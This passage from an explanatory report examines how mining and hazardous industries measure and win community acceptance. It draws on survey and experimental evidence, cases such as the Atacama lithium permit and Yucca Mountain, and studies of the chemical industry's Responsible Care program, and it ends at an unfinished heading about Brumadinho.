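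National opinion can still matter to a mine. At Juukan Gorge, large shareholders rather than neighbors forced out Rio Tinto's executives. But a company that cites a national poll to a village doesn't address the village's own concerns.

### Two villages with the same score

Averages can mislead even when a company surveys the right people. Imagine two villages, Upton and Downham, each with 100 adults who rate the statement "I accept the mine" from 1 to 5.

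| Answer | Upton | Downham |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 0 | 45 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Hardly anyone in Upton cares much either way, but 45 people in Downham firmly oppose the mine, and just a few of them could block a road. The median (middle) answer is 3 in both villages, so reporting that instead would not show this difference.

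Next, the mining company gives jobs to Downham's ten undecided people, and all ten move from 3 to 5. The average rises to 3.2, and a manager might report that relations are improving. But Downham still has 45 opponents, and they may be angrier because the jobs went to other people. Something like this may have happened around Bear Creek's deposit, where only some communities got jobs.

The company could avoid this mistake by publishing the whole spread of answers, but it would still have to decide how much each answer should count. If Downham's opponents all live beside the stream and its supporters all live on the hill, counting everyone equally is a choice that favors the larger group. Stuart and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled how to weigh groups that disagree, or how much agreement a social license requires.

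### Should anyone measure it?

Vanclay thinks that a social license is only a metaphor and that nobody should measure it. It changes all the time, so a single assessment can't capture it, and communities grant it, so a company can't just declare that it has one. Vanclay co-wrote a 2017 study that applied Thomson and Boutilier's model, so the objection is probably more to the score than to the ideas behind it.

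Boutilier and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2012. They wrote that managers cannot put the idea into practice unless they can measure it, and that measuring it means measuring the social and political risks and opportunities that stakeholders present. This is a sensible aim for a mine manager choosing between a training scheme and a new complaints office, but it also confirms critics' suspicion that the score measures danger to the company.

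Dumbrell gives a better reason for measuring acceptance. Companies can invoke a social license to defend what they already planned to do, and it is unclear how they know whether they have one. On this view, a company that claims its neighbors accept it should provide some evidence.

Companies can address Vanclay's point about change over time by repeating the survey, and SEA Gas wanted Dumbrell's results as a baseline for doing so. The point about who grants the license is harder to address. SEA Gas's contractors asked landholders the questions during the company's annual consultation, and only 21% of the 592 landholders gave usable answers. The survey covered landholders because they could disrupt the company's operations, so it left out families who lived just outside the pipeline's strip of land but close enough to worry about an explosion.

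A survey can measure trust, perceived fairness and acceptance about as well as it can measure other attitudes. The results can be useful to a company, for example by showing that its neighbors think it never listens. But a company is wrong to treat a good score as a license, because nobody has agreed on whose views count or what score is high enough. Even unanimous approval would not settle whether people ought to accept a practice. *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that a community's acceptance is only one consideration among several.

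Glückler and Gutiérrez would study the relationship between a company and a community instead of scoring individuals. They define a social license as a stable pattern of dealings in which each side has expectations that the other regards as legitimate, and breaking them brings sanctions, such as protests if the company pollutes the water. A researcher would therefore examine local laws and customs, follow the negotiations, and see whether shared expectations emerge. In earlier work on water management in Chile's Aconcagua basin, the same two researchers analyzed 82 meetings over two years and found that participants did not work out acceptable measures until the 38th. A survey after the tenth meeting would probably have found many people still arguing and missed the progress they were making. However, few companies or communities will pay a researcher to attend so many meetings, and the results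 are hard to compare between places.

### When silence is not acceptance

Checking for protests is the easiest way to test acceptance, but it is unreliable because what happens to a project doesn't always reflect what people think of it. Stuart and colleagues describe how people gather information from their own experience, their neighbors, the media and officials, and form a view of the company and of what everyone else thinks of it. From this they reach a judgment, which affects the mine only if they act on it and have enough power for the action to matter. A mine can also close for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in the price of copper, so a closure doesn't prove that the community rejected it.

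Glückler and Gutiérrez describe three situations in which people stay quiet without having given a social license.

A community's silence is weak evidence of approval where opponents face coercion. Venezuela's government did not consult the affected communities before signing a contract that let the oil company Chevron expand its production there, and those communities did not demand a say. The government had a record of using the police against dissent, and it restricted foreign funding for groups that campaigned for political rights. Fear can also silence people in a democracy. In Colombia's Cesar mining region, collusion between companies and paramilitaries has been linked to massacres and forced displacement. In June 2024 a US federal court in Florida found the banana company Chiquita liable for substantially assisting Colombian paramilitaries, who had helped to seize peasants' land and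 suppress union organizers.

Communities sometimes accept a project because they know little about the harm it could do. The Sydvaranger iron mine in northern Norway ran from 1910 to 1997, and when a new owner reopened it in 2009, nobody resisted. Local people knew the mine, or thought they did, and did not ask for an environmental assessment. The owner soon sought to double production and began using chemicals it had no approval to use. Opposition grew, and one resident later recalled that they had not known reopening would mean permits to dump more waste in the fjord. On Bangka Island in Indonesia, villagers at first accepted offshore dredging for tin because they knew little about its effects. A quarter of the supporters admitted that they had gone along with the majority.

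**Dependence.** Some of the dirtiest pulp mills in Gunningham and colleagues' study met no local opposition because they stood in company towns, where one employer supports nearly everyone. People at Sydvaranger also said they had been "asleep", and came to think that officials were mainly protecting the jobs.

Dependence is the hardest of these to judge. Nobody has threatened or deceived the people of a company town, and Glückler and Gutiérrez acknowledge that the company typically gives them what they expect from it, mostly work. A mill worker who dislikes the smell but wants the wages has made a reasonable choice, and it would be condescending to say that she hasn't really accepted the mill. But she might choose differently if there were another employer within fifty miles, so her acceptance, though real, is evidence about the local job market as much as about the mill.

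A questionnaire would not reliably detect any of this. Frightened people may give an interviewer the safe answer. People who don't know about the chemicals will sincerely say they accept the mine, and the score will be high until they find out. A company town might even score higher than other places on Thomson and Boutilier's scale. Its residents would strongly agree that their community needs the company to maintain its economic performance, and the questionnaire counts that answer as economic legitimacy.

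## What do companies do to keep acceptance, and what does losing it cost?

Most companies rely on the same few tools to address their neighbors' distrust, using them at different points in a project's life. The tools differ greatly in how well they let a community hold the company to its promises.

### From the first meeting to closure

Consultation does the most good before the company has settled its plans, such as a truck route past a school. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, found that mining companies were more likely to withdraw from a project or fundamentally redesign it in response to early conflict. Later conflict tended to lead to smaller changes or extra community programs, which compensate people for harm but don't reduce it.

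A community can enforce consultation only where the law requires it, as Convention 169 does for indigenous peoples. Even then, a meeting may achieve little. According to research that Glückler and Gutiérrez cite, villagers on Bangka Island misunderstood the purpose of the public meetings about tin dredging and played no active part in the decision.

The next step is usually an impact assessment. The company, or a consultancy it pays, studies how the project would affect things like water, housing and jobs, and proposes ways to limit the damage. A government agency then approves the assessment, rejects it or asks for changes. The assessment gives the community specific claims to dispute. If it predicts that the water table will fall by a meter, a farmer with a shallow well knows what to object to. But enforcement is up to the agency, and the farmer can only urge it to act.

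Harvey and Bice (2014), in *Social impact assessment, social development programmes and social licence to operate*, complain that companies mostly treat the social part of impact assessments as a hurdle to getting a permit. They say consultants write long volumes for distant officials, and hardly anyone opens them again except for an audit. They base this on their combined 50 years of experience in the extractive industries rather than on a sample of assessments, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

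A negotiated agreement is a contract between the company and a community, which typically promises jobs, work for local firms or a share of the mine's income. The wording of that share matters a lot. If a mine sells $500 million of copper in a year and reports costs of $480 million, a community entitled to 2% of revenue receives $10 million, while one entitled to 10% of profit receives only $2 million. The company also has more room to argue about its costs than about its sales. A community can usually go to court or arbitration if the company breaks the contract, so this is the easiest of the tools to enforce, at least for people who signed and can afford a lawyer. But the contract protects them only as well as they understood what they were signing, and the agreement that the owners of Juukan Gorge had signed did not protect the site.

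Once work begins, people need a way to complain. Under a typical grievance procedure, a villager whose wall has cracked after blasting reports it, and the company records the complaint, sends someone to look and replies by a deadline. If she rejects the company's offer, a good procedure lets her take the case to somebody outside the company. Otherwise the company judges its own conduct, and her only recourse is a lawsuit or a protest. Franks and colleagues found that conflicts tended to start with campaigns and formal complaints and then turn into physical protest, so a company that tracks complaints will often get some warning. Two of the companies they interviewed were introducing a standard complaint system across all their operations.

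Joint monitoring can help when people distrust a company too much to believe its water tests, however accurate they are. Residents and company staff can take the samples together, or the residents can choose an expert to check the company's figures. But access to the results doesn't give residents the right to halt operations. Unless the agreement specifies what happens when pollution passes a limit, they can only publicize the reading or send it to a regulator.

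A closure plan sets out what the company will do when the ore runs out, such as making the pit safe and treating the water that drains from it. At Quellaveco, a copper project in southern Peru, people feared a permanent change to the course of the region's main river, and the mining company Anglo American committed to restoring the river after mining ended. The company has to keep a promise like this decades later, when it may have sold the mine or gone bankrupt. The community will also have lost its leverage by then, since blocking the road to a closed mine would do little financial damage. A government can reduce this risk by making the company set aside money for the cleanup in advance.

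### What conflict costs a company

These tools take time and money, so managers want to know what they would lose without them. Franks and colleagues interviewed 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, and analyzed 50 cases of prolonged or escalated conflict between mines and communities. Opponents blockaded the project in 25 cases, and 15 projects were suspended or abandoned. At least one person died in 21 cases. The researchers chose cases that were well documented or that they knew first-hand, so these proportions apply to serious, well-known conflicts, not to mining in general.

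Interviewees said that the most frequent cost was lost productivity from delay. They gave very different figures for different kinds of project:

| What the conflict stopped | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Early mineral exploration | About $10,000 a day |
| Advanced exploration, with drilling | Up to $50,000 a day |
| An energy project's supply route, blocked for seven days | $20,000 a day |
| An entire operation, after a few power lines were out of use | $750,000 a day |
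| Production at a major mine that cost $3–5 billion to build | About $20 million a week |

The last figure is in net present value, which is what future income is worth today. The copper is still in the ground after a delay, but money that arrives later is worth less to the company and its lenders. At $20 million a week, for example, a six-month (26-week) delay would cost $520 million, or between 10% and 17% of what such a mine costs to build.

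Several interviewees reported the figure of $20 million a week, and Franks and colleagues checked it against the published accounts of a Latin American mine. A nine-month delay there during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the project's costs, or about $19 million a week. This match offers only limited support, because the accounts recorded extra project costs while the interviewees were estimating the value of delayed production. Still, both figures suggest that delaying a very large mine costs many millions of dollars a week.

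The greatest costs came from projects that companies could not pursue, expand or sell. After the referendum in Esquel, the gold mine's developers wrote off $379 million in assets and gave up reserves they had valued at $1.33 billion. In India, a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources planned a bauxite mine to supply its $1 billion refinery. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine could go ahead only if the local village councils supported it. All 12 rejected it, so the company had to find ore elsewhere. Redesigning a project can also be expensive. Quellaveco's estimated cost rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion after Anglo American made changes that included finding other sources of water.

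Interviewees thought that companies most often overlooked the cost of their own managers' time. One company assumed that the manager of a mine or oil field would spend 5% of the working week on risks involving local people and other stakeholders, but in one Asia-Pacific country the actual figure was as high as 50%. At other companies, senior managers estimated that operations bringing in a tenth or less of the company's income took up more than 80% of senior management's time.

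These numbers have several weaknesses. Some interviewees worked in community relations or sustainability, and several people said that putting a price on conflict helped such staff get senior management's attention, so they had a motive to remember the expensive cases. One company's internal review put its losses from "nontechnical" risks at more than $6 billion over two years, but that total included slow permits and national politics as well as community conflict. The figures also measure only what conflict cost, so a manager can't tell from them how much of a $520 million loss better consultation would have avoided.

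A company that knows how much conflict costs may also decide to budget for it. At least one project budget already included a 50% margin for delays caused by community conflict. Franks and colleagues warn that companies could become good at accounting for conflict without dealing with its causes. None of these figures includes the losses conflict caused people living nearby.

### Seven years for a lithium permit

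A lithium company in northern Chile used several of the tools after first trying to manage without them. On the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat, companies pump salty water, or brine, into ponds, where the sun evaporates the water and concentrates the lithium. In 2009 Rockwood Lithium, now part of the American company Albemarle, applied to modify its ponds and expand production. Glückler and Gutiérrez used official records, company reports and earlier research to reconstruct what followed.

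Rockwood wanted approval and no trouble. The indigenous communities, represented by the Consejo de Pueblos Atacameños (CPA), wanted recognition of their rights, fair compensation, a role in monitoring the salt flat, and access to the data. The municipality wanted the project to consider local people's well-being. Regional agencies mostly cared about the resources they managed, such as water.

At first Rockwood pursued only the legal license. This had worked in the past because governments and mining companies had excluded the communities from decisions about new projects since the 1980s. But Chile had endorsed the UN declaration on indigenous rights in 2007 and ratified Convention 169 in 2008. Glückler and Gutiérrez suspect that the company expected an expansion at an existing site to be simple and did not realize how much the rules had changed.

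The environmental agency rejected the application in 2011, finding that the company had not done enough to limit or compensate for harm to natural resources, local communities and the scenery. Toconao had objected that the project would bring the area little benefit and that the community had no part in monitoring the brine and fresh water. The national geology service wanted the company to better analyze how the brine and fresh water interact and to change its model of the effects of pumping.

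Rockwood appealed, and in 2012 it began talking to the CPA. In 2014 the two sides signed a memorandum on how they would negotiate. Later that year the company submitted a revised assessment, and the agency again found it inadequate. Rockwood submitted another revision in 2015, which the agency approved. In 2016 the company received its permit and signed a full agreement with the CPA.

The agreement has no end date and applies for as long as the company operates on the salt flat, whereas many such agreements expire with the mining lease. It includes:

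- annual payments to the communities, near the top of the range that companies pay indigenous peoples anywhere in the world;
- a permanent working group, in which the company reports on its operations;
- a protocol for monitoring the salt flat together, and an environmental committee;
- a technical secretariat of environmental professionals, who help the communities oversee the company.

The monitoring terms most directly address Toconao's complaints. The secretariat may matter most, because a community that receives a spreadsheet of brine levels needs someone who can interpret it. Glückler and Gutiérrez could not confirm that the agreement helped the company get its permit. The agency had rejected the 2014 assessment even after the memorandum, so better relations with the CPA evidently could not make up for weak technical work. But government bodies mentioned the agreement favorably in their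 final comments and required the company to honor it, which gives the communities some official backing beyond the contract.

Glückler and Gutiérrez did no fieldwork on the case, so they could not say how the two sides reached consensus or what community members said to one another. Researchers disagree about what such agreements mean. In *Negotiated Agreements, Indigenous Peoples and Extractive Industry in the Salar de Atacama*, O'Faircheallaigh and Babidge (2023) note that many scholars think the agreements merely give the appearance of consent while extraction goes on. O'Faircheallaigh and Babidge reply that this view treats each agreement in isolation and ignores the possibility that indigenous peoples use agreements as part of a broader strategy.

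Water is still a concern. Albemarle says it uses minimal water compared with others in the basin, but it has arranged to buy up to 500 liters of desalinated seawater a second from 2027, if the supplier gets its permits and finishes construction.

Payments have also led to a dispute with the state. In 2021 CORFO, Chile's economic development agency, accused Albemarle of underpaying commissions. Albemarle agreed in 2024 to pay $15 million to settle, according to Creamer Media's *Chile gives Albemarle option to boost lithium quota*. A community entitled to a share of a company's income would presumably find underpayment harder to detect than a government agency does.

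Auditors for the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance's *Independent Assessment of Albemarle's Planta Salar de Atacama Lithium Operation* (2023) visited the area in March 2022 and met representatives of four communities, including Toconao, without anyone from Albemarle present. This makes it easier for people to speak freely, though a representative's opinion may differ from those of other residents.

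### Fair process at Waihi

Rockwood began negotiating after a rejection. At Waihi in New Zealand, the mining company Newmont ran a gold operation with an open pit, several underground mines, a processing plant and waste storage, all very close to the local community. Its managers had to deal with the neighbors constantly.

A company that uses procedural fairness as a management method plans how to make a decision as well as what to decide. For example, if it wants to blast rock under a street, it could ask residents which hours are worst, explain what it can and cannot change, and adjust the timetable, instead of just mailing them one. It could then send everyone the vibration readings.

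Lacey, Carr-Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *The art and science of community relations*, used mixed methods to study what shaped relations at Waihi. They found that people's trust in the company rested on procedural fairness, which agrees with Moffat and Zhang's path model. They also identified several initiatives that the company, residents and others had developed together through voluntary, facilitated negotiations, held alongside the legal process for approving the mine. They concluded that these negotiations allowed the operation to go ahead.

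The study shows that a company can negotiate a fair process even with people who live very close to its mine. It can't show how much difference the process made, because there was no similar mine whose managers had skipped the negotiations. Moffat and Zhang co-wrote the Waihi study, so it is not an independent test of their model.

New Zealand's law may be part of the explanation. The Resource Management Act had let opponents of a pulp mill threaten years of delay, so a mining company facing the same law would have had good reason to bargain. In a country where neighbors can't threaten such delays, managers might find it easier to skip a fair process.

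### Does community spending buy acceptance?

Companies also pay for clinics, schools, sports fields and scholarships. Unlike compensation, this spending may be unrelated to the harm the project causes, as when a company that pollutes a stream builds a football field.

In 2014 Martinez and Franks examined community development programs at two Chilean mining operations. According to *Social licence to operate and impact assessment*, they found that the programs were a "necessary but insufficient factor" in gaining legitimacy and a social license. Even well-meant projects could damage a company's standing if they were badly planned, seemed superficial or gave the community no share in running them.

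This conclusion is more convincing in saying that spending is insufficient than in saying that it is necessary. Both companies spent money on their neighbors, and showing that spending is necessary would require looking at companies that spent nothing. In Dumbrell's comparison of cases, even economic gains were not strictly necessary.

Other evidence also suggests that money is not enough. The Mirrar people, Aboriginal landowners in northern Australia, received the country's most generous community payments from the Ranger uranium mine for many years but continued to oppose uranium mining. Harvey and Bice argue that generosity can backfire because people in many societies maintain relationships by exchanging gifts, and a gift too large to return may cause dependence and resentment. They also worry that companies start to treat spending as an offset and pay for a clinic when they could have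 changed the design of the mine.

Companies sometimes choose projects to suit themselves. A manager told Glückler and Gutiérrez about firms that work only on education, even in places where people need something else more.

Yet money does win some people over. On Bangka Island, most of the villagers who supported the dredging gave compensation and royalties as their main reason. Spending can also weaken opposition without persuading the opponents. In *What influences community positions towards nearby mining projects*, a 2014 thesis on eight communities in Brazil and Chile, the communities with less conflict depended more on the mine economically. In the more independent communities, company programs could co-opt some residents and divide them from the rest, and collective resistance broke down.

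Some governments, including South Africa's and Peru's, have begun to make local development programs a condition of the legal license. If a program includes a clinic, officials can then insist that the company build it. Harvey and Bice accept such conditions if the benefits reach the communities the mine directly affects and the company pays correspondingly less to the central government. But a legal duty to build a clinic does not give residents a say in whether they would rather have a cleaner stream, and Martinez and Franks found that programs could fail without that kind of local control.

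## Does evidence of safety make the public accept a hazardous industry?

A company that cannot win acceptance by paying for a clinic may try to prove that its site is safe. The copper company in the valley, for example, could have an engineer show the villagers that its waste dam would survive a severe earthquake. This approach assumes that the villagers object because they overestimate the danger, and that they will stop objecting once they see the figures.

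Few researchers have directly tested whether evidence of safety makes the public accept a hazardous industry. The nearest evidence suggests that safety figures mostly reassure people who already trust whoever presents them. Giving people a say over the project, or the power to stop it, may increase acceptance more than the figures do.

### Four letters about an imaginary mine

The CSIRO letter experiment comes closest to a direct test. For *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018) surveyed 1,221 adults in regional Australia. Each read a letter from a fictional company proposing a mine near a fictional town, then answered questions as if they lived there.

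The researchers randomly gave each person one of four letters:

- a basic letter, with the size and lifetime of the project and an invitation to a meeting;
- the basic letter plus information on benefits, mainly a forecast by independent economists of 200–400 lasting local jobs;
- the basic letter plus information on governance and engagement, including a working committee with a majority of residents, heavy legal penalties for breaking environmental rules, and a chance to comment on the company's environmental plan;
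- a letter with all of this information.

They also varied what the company wanted to extract (iron ore, coal, metals for electronics, or coal seam gas), which made 16 combinations. The letters had similar effects across all four industries. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, without and then with each kind of information.

| What people rated | Benefits information | Governance and engagement information |
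|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the mine | 5.0 → 5.2 | No significant effect |
| Fair sharing of benefits | 4.3 → 4.5 | 4.4 → 4.5 (not significant) |
| The company's openness and honesty | 4.4 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 4.6 |
| Procedural fairness | No significant effect | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Confidence in governance | No significant effect | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Trust in the company | 4.1 → 4.2 (not significant) | 4.0 → 4.3 |
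| Acceptance of the mine | 4.2 → 4.3 (not significant) | 4.2 → 4.4 |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.5 → 3.6 (not significant) | 3.7 → 3.5 |

Only the information on governance and engagement significantly raised trust and acceptance, and the effects were small. Average acceptance was 4.6 in Western Australia and 4.0 in New South Wales, a difference about three times the effect of the letter.

It is also unclear how much better the governance information worked than the benefits information. It raised acceptance by 0.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the benefits information, but McCrea and colleagues don't report testing whether the two effects differ. The governance letter was also much longer and contained several promises, so nobody can tell whether readers liked the committee, the penalties or the chance to comment.

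Neither kind of information changed how much dust, noise and damage people expected from the mine, but readers of the governance letter became slightly more willing to accept it. People can therefore become more accepting of a project without coming to believe that it is safer.

The experiment did not include a letter with evidence of safety, such as how the company would keep dust off the town. McCrea and colleagues call this an important next question, because people who expected more harm were less accepting and more inclined to oppose the mine. A letter that convinced them the harm would be small would probably help, but it might change their beliefs as little as a paragraph about hundreds of jobs did. That paragraph changed perceived benefits by only 0.2 points and had no significant effect on acceptance, even though perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance in the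 researchers' statistical model.

### Why bad news counts for more

People who can't check a safety claim themselves have to decide whether to trust the person making it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that distrust, rather than public ignorance or irrationality, drives many conflicts over risk. He also argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain, which researchers call the asymmetry principle.

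Slovic and three colleagues showed people 45 invented pieces of news about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and asked how far each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. They found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good news raised it by 3.07. If these effects simply added up, three pieces of good news would roughly cancel two pieces of bad news. The asymmetry is clear, but milder than Slovic's warning that a single mishap can destroy trust "in an instant" suggests.

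Judging by the ranking of the individual items, participants cared more about honesty and outside control than about the safety record itself. Among the good news, a local board's authority to close the plant raised trust the most. Five years without a problem ranked only about halfway down the list, below giving the community access to the plant's records, and one year without a problem ranked near the bottom. Among the bad news, falsified records damaged trust the most, while a serious accident that the plant brought under control did very little damage.

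A small survey in New Zealand also supports this. In *Trust, engagement, information and social licence*, Edwards, Fleming and colleagues (2018) asked 128 members of the public about industries that use natural resources. They found that honesty had the most influence on trust, and dishonesty the most on distrust.

### Challenges to the asymmetry

Slovic's participants judged a nuclear plant, and many people dislike nuclear power. The participants may have given the bad news more weight because it confirmed what they already believed, rather than because it was bad.

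Prior opinion does not fully explain why bad news has more effect than good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry judged both good and bad news about it as less positive than people who trusted it did. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted news to fit those views, but among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good.

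Eiser and White then attributed the same 12 events to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect for nuclear power, as Slovic had found, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals. They had found a similar pattern with food additives, where bad news outweighed good for colorings but good news tended to outweigh bad for vitamins.

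They also found that the kind of good news mattered. In a second study of nuclear managers, on a scale from −3 to +3, a good event raised trust by 0.83, but a good policy, such as careful training for all employees, raised it by 1.69. A bad policy lowered it by 1.68, so the asymmetry disappeared for policies. Eiser and White think this is because a policy covers many future occasions while an event covers only one. On this view, the copper company would gain more trust by telling villagers that an outside engineer will inspect the dam every month than by announcing that it passed an inspection in May.

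Most of these studies used invented news, and people may not react to a real accident as they say they would. Eiser and two colleagues happened to have surveyed people living about 16 kilometers from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they contacted the same people again afterward. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

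A company that people already distrust has the greatest need to reassure them, but they are the most likely to discount its evidence of safety. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, adds that trust matters more for some hazards and groups of people than for others, and that most of the research consists of surveys, which provide little evidence of cause and effect.

### Nuclear waste

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so nobody can show that a repository for it is safe by running one and watching what happens. Engineers instead write a safety case based on models of how rock, water and metal will behave, and few residents can check those models.

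According to *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, people who accepted temporary storage facilities were more likely to trust the authorities' information about them. As with the mining surveys, this does not show whether trust or acceptance came first.

The United States chose a nuclear waste site before it had local agreement. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, in a law Nevadans often call the "Screw Nevada Bill". Nevada could object, but Congress could override the objection by passing a resolution in both chambers, according to PolicyRisk, a policy reference site. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in April 2002. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him, and the Senate followed in July after a decisive procedural vote of 60 to 39.

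The Department of Energy applied in 2008 for a license to build the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, and the Obama administration then suspended the project. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished their safety review in January 2015. They found that the design met the requirements for keeping waste contained after closure, but that the department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. Nevada continued to oppose the project. The Nevada Independent's *Yucca Mountain rises again in Congress* notes that generations of the state's politicians in both parties have opposed it.

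Nevada disputes the safety evidence, so this is not a clear example of people accepting the evidence and still refusing. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects says that the license application contains significant safety flaws. Congress had also ruled out every other site before most of the research was done, so Nevadans had some reason to suspect that the research would support a decision already made. Officials in Nye County, which contains the mountain, supported the project, while the state government opposed it.

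Yucca Mountain is still the only site that the law authorizes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The first Trump administration asked in three successive budgets for money to revive the project, and Congress refused each time. On January 28, 2026, the Department of Energy instead invited states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include waste disposal. The Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) welcomed this the next day as a further sign that Yucca Mountain was not viable. In April the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that the department would probably have to work with Congress to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026). An article circulated by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert lists Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma,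 Tennessee and Utah as tentative finalists.

Finland gave municipalities a veto that the national government could not override. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and parliament approved it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. The company building it, Posiva, received a construction license in 2015, applied for an operating license in 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024. The regulator was still reviewing the application in 2025.

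In Canada, the industry-funded Nuclear Waste Management Organization began looking for a willing host in 2010, and 22 communities expressed interest. By 2024 two areas of Ontario remained. The council of Ignace, a small town in the northwest, voted in favor in July. In October, only 51% of voters in the farming municipality of South Bruce voted in favor. After members of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to continue, the organization chose the area near Ignace. The project still needs federal approval and is unlikely to open before the 2040s. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, has challenged the choice in court, arguing that the site lies in its territory.

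An earlier Canadian project is a better test than Yucca Mountain of whether safety evidence wins public acceptance. Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury waste less radioactive than spent fuel near Lake Huron, beside an existing nuclear plant. A federal review panel concluded in 2015 that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm, and the local municipality supported it. Despite the panel's finding, members of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against the project in January 2020 by 1,058 to 170. The company dropped the plan because it had promised not to build without the Nation's agreement.

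The right to refuse a nuclear waste repository may not fully explain why Eurajoki and Ignace accepted one. Eurajoki already had two reactors, which brought jobs and tax revenue, and its residents were used to living near nuclear technology. Ignace will receive large payments. A voluntary process also lets unwilling communities drop out, so it may succeed by finding places where people were already fairly willing, without changing many minds. That would still help a government that needs to bury waste, and it would have spared the United States decades of conflict with Nevada. The safety case still matters, since few councils would volunteer for a repository if their own advisers expected it to leak.

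### The chemical industry's safety code

The chemical industry tried to restore public confidence in all its companies at once. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Individual companies could do little about this because, according to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

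Responsible Care, which members of the main American trade association ratified in October 1989, was meant to improve both the chemical industry's performance and its image. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes called for actions such as running a program to cut waste, but set no target for the size of the cut. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

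King and Lenox checked whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

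Members were dirtier than expected when the program began, and they did not improve faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly. That result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but this method relies on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. We can therefore be fairly confident that membership did not speed up the reductions, but not that it slowed them down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have told its neighbors that it was getting cleaner.

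King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had since replaced the codes with a modern management system.

A later study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), reached a more favorable conclusion about accidents. It followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with more dangerous plants might have been more eager to join, so this comparison could make the program look worse than it was.

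To correct for this, the researchers needed a factor that affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. They chose the share of its toxic pollution made up of air pollutants that the law already required it to cut. Joining required fewer additional changes from a company with a large share, since it had to make many of the promised reductions anyway. With this correction, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a 69% reduction.

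That figure is uncertain, and the true benefit could be much smaller. In a presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. It also implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the program, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the program, also favored the program but gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100.

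One study measured pollution and the other measured accidents, so they do not contradict each other. The accident researchers also studied pollution, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), and agreed with King and Lenox that members had not reduced it. They suggest that a company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and lead to lawsuits, while cutting pollution that the law allows often requires expensive equipment and brings in no money.

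The association made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but this has not clearly reduced accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

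None of these studies measured whether neighbors became more accepting. The nearest evidence is about investors. When one chemical company has an accident, the share prices of others can fall too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory program, Responsible Care. The program may therefore have protected the industry's reputation among investors even though members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. If so, a company can gain credibility from a safety program without performing better, at least among people who can't easily check its performance.

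### A certified dam at Brumadinho

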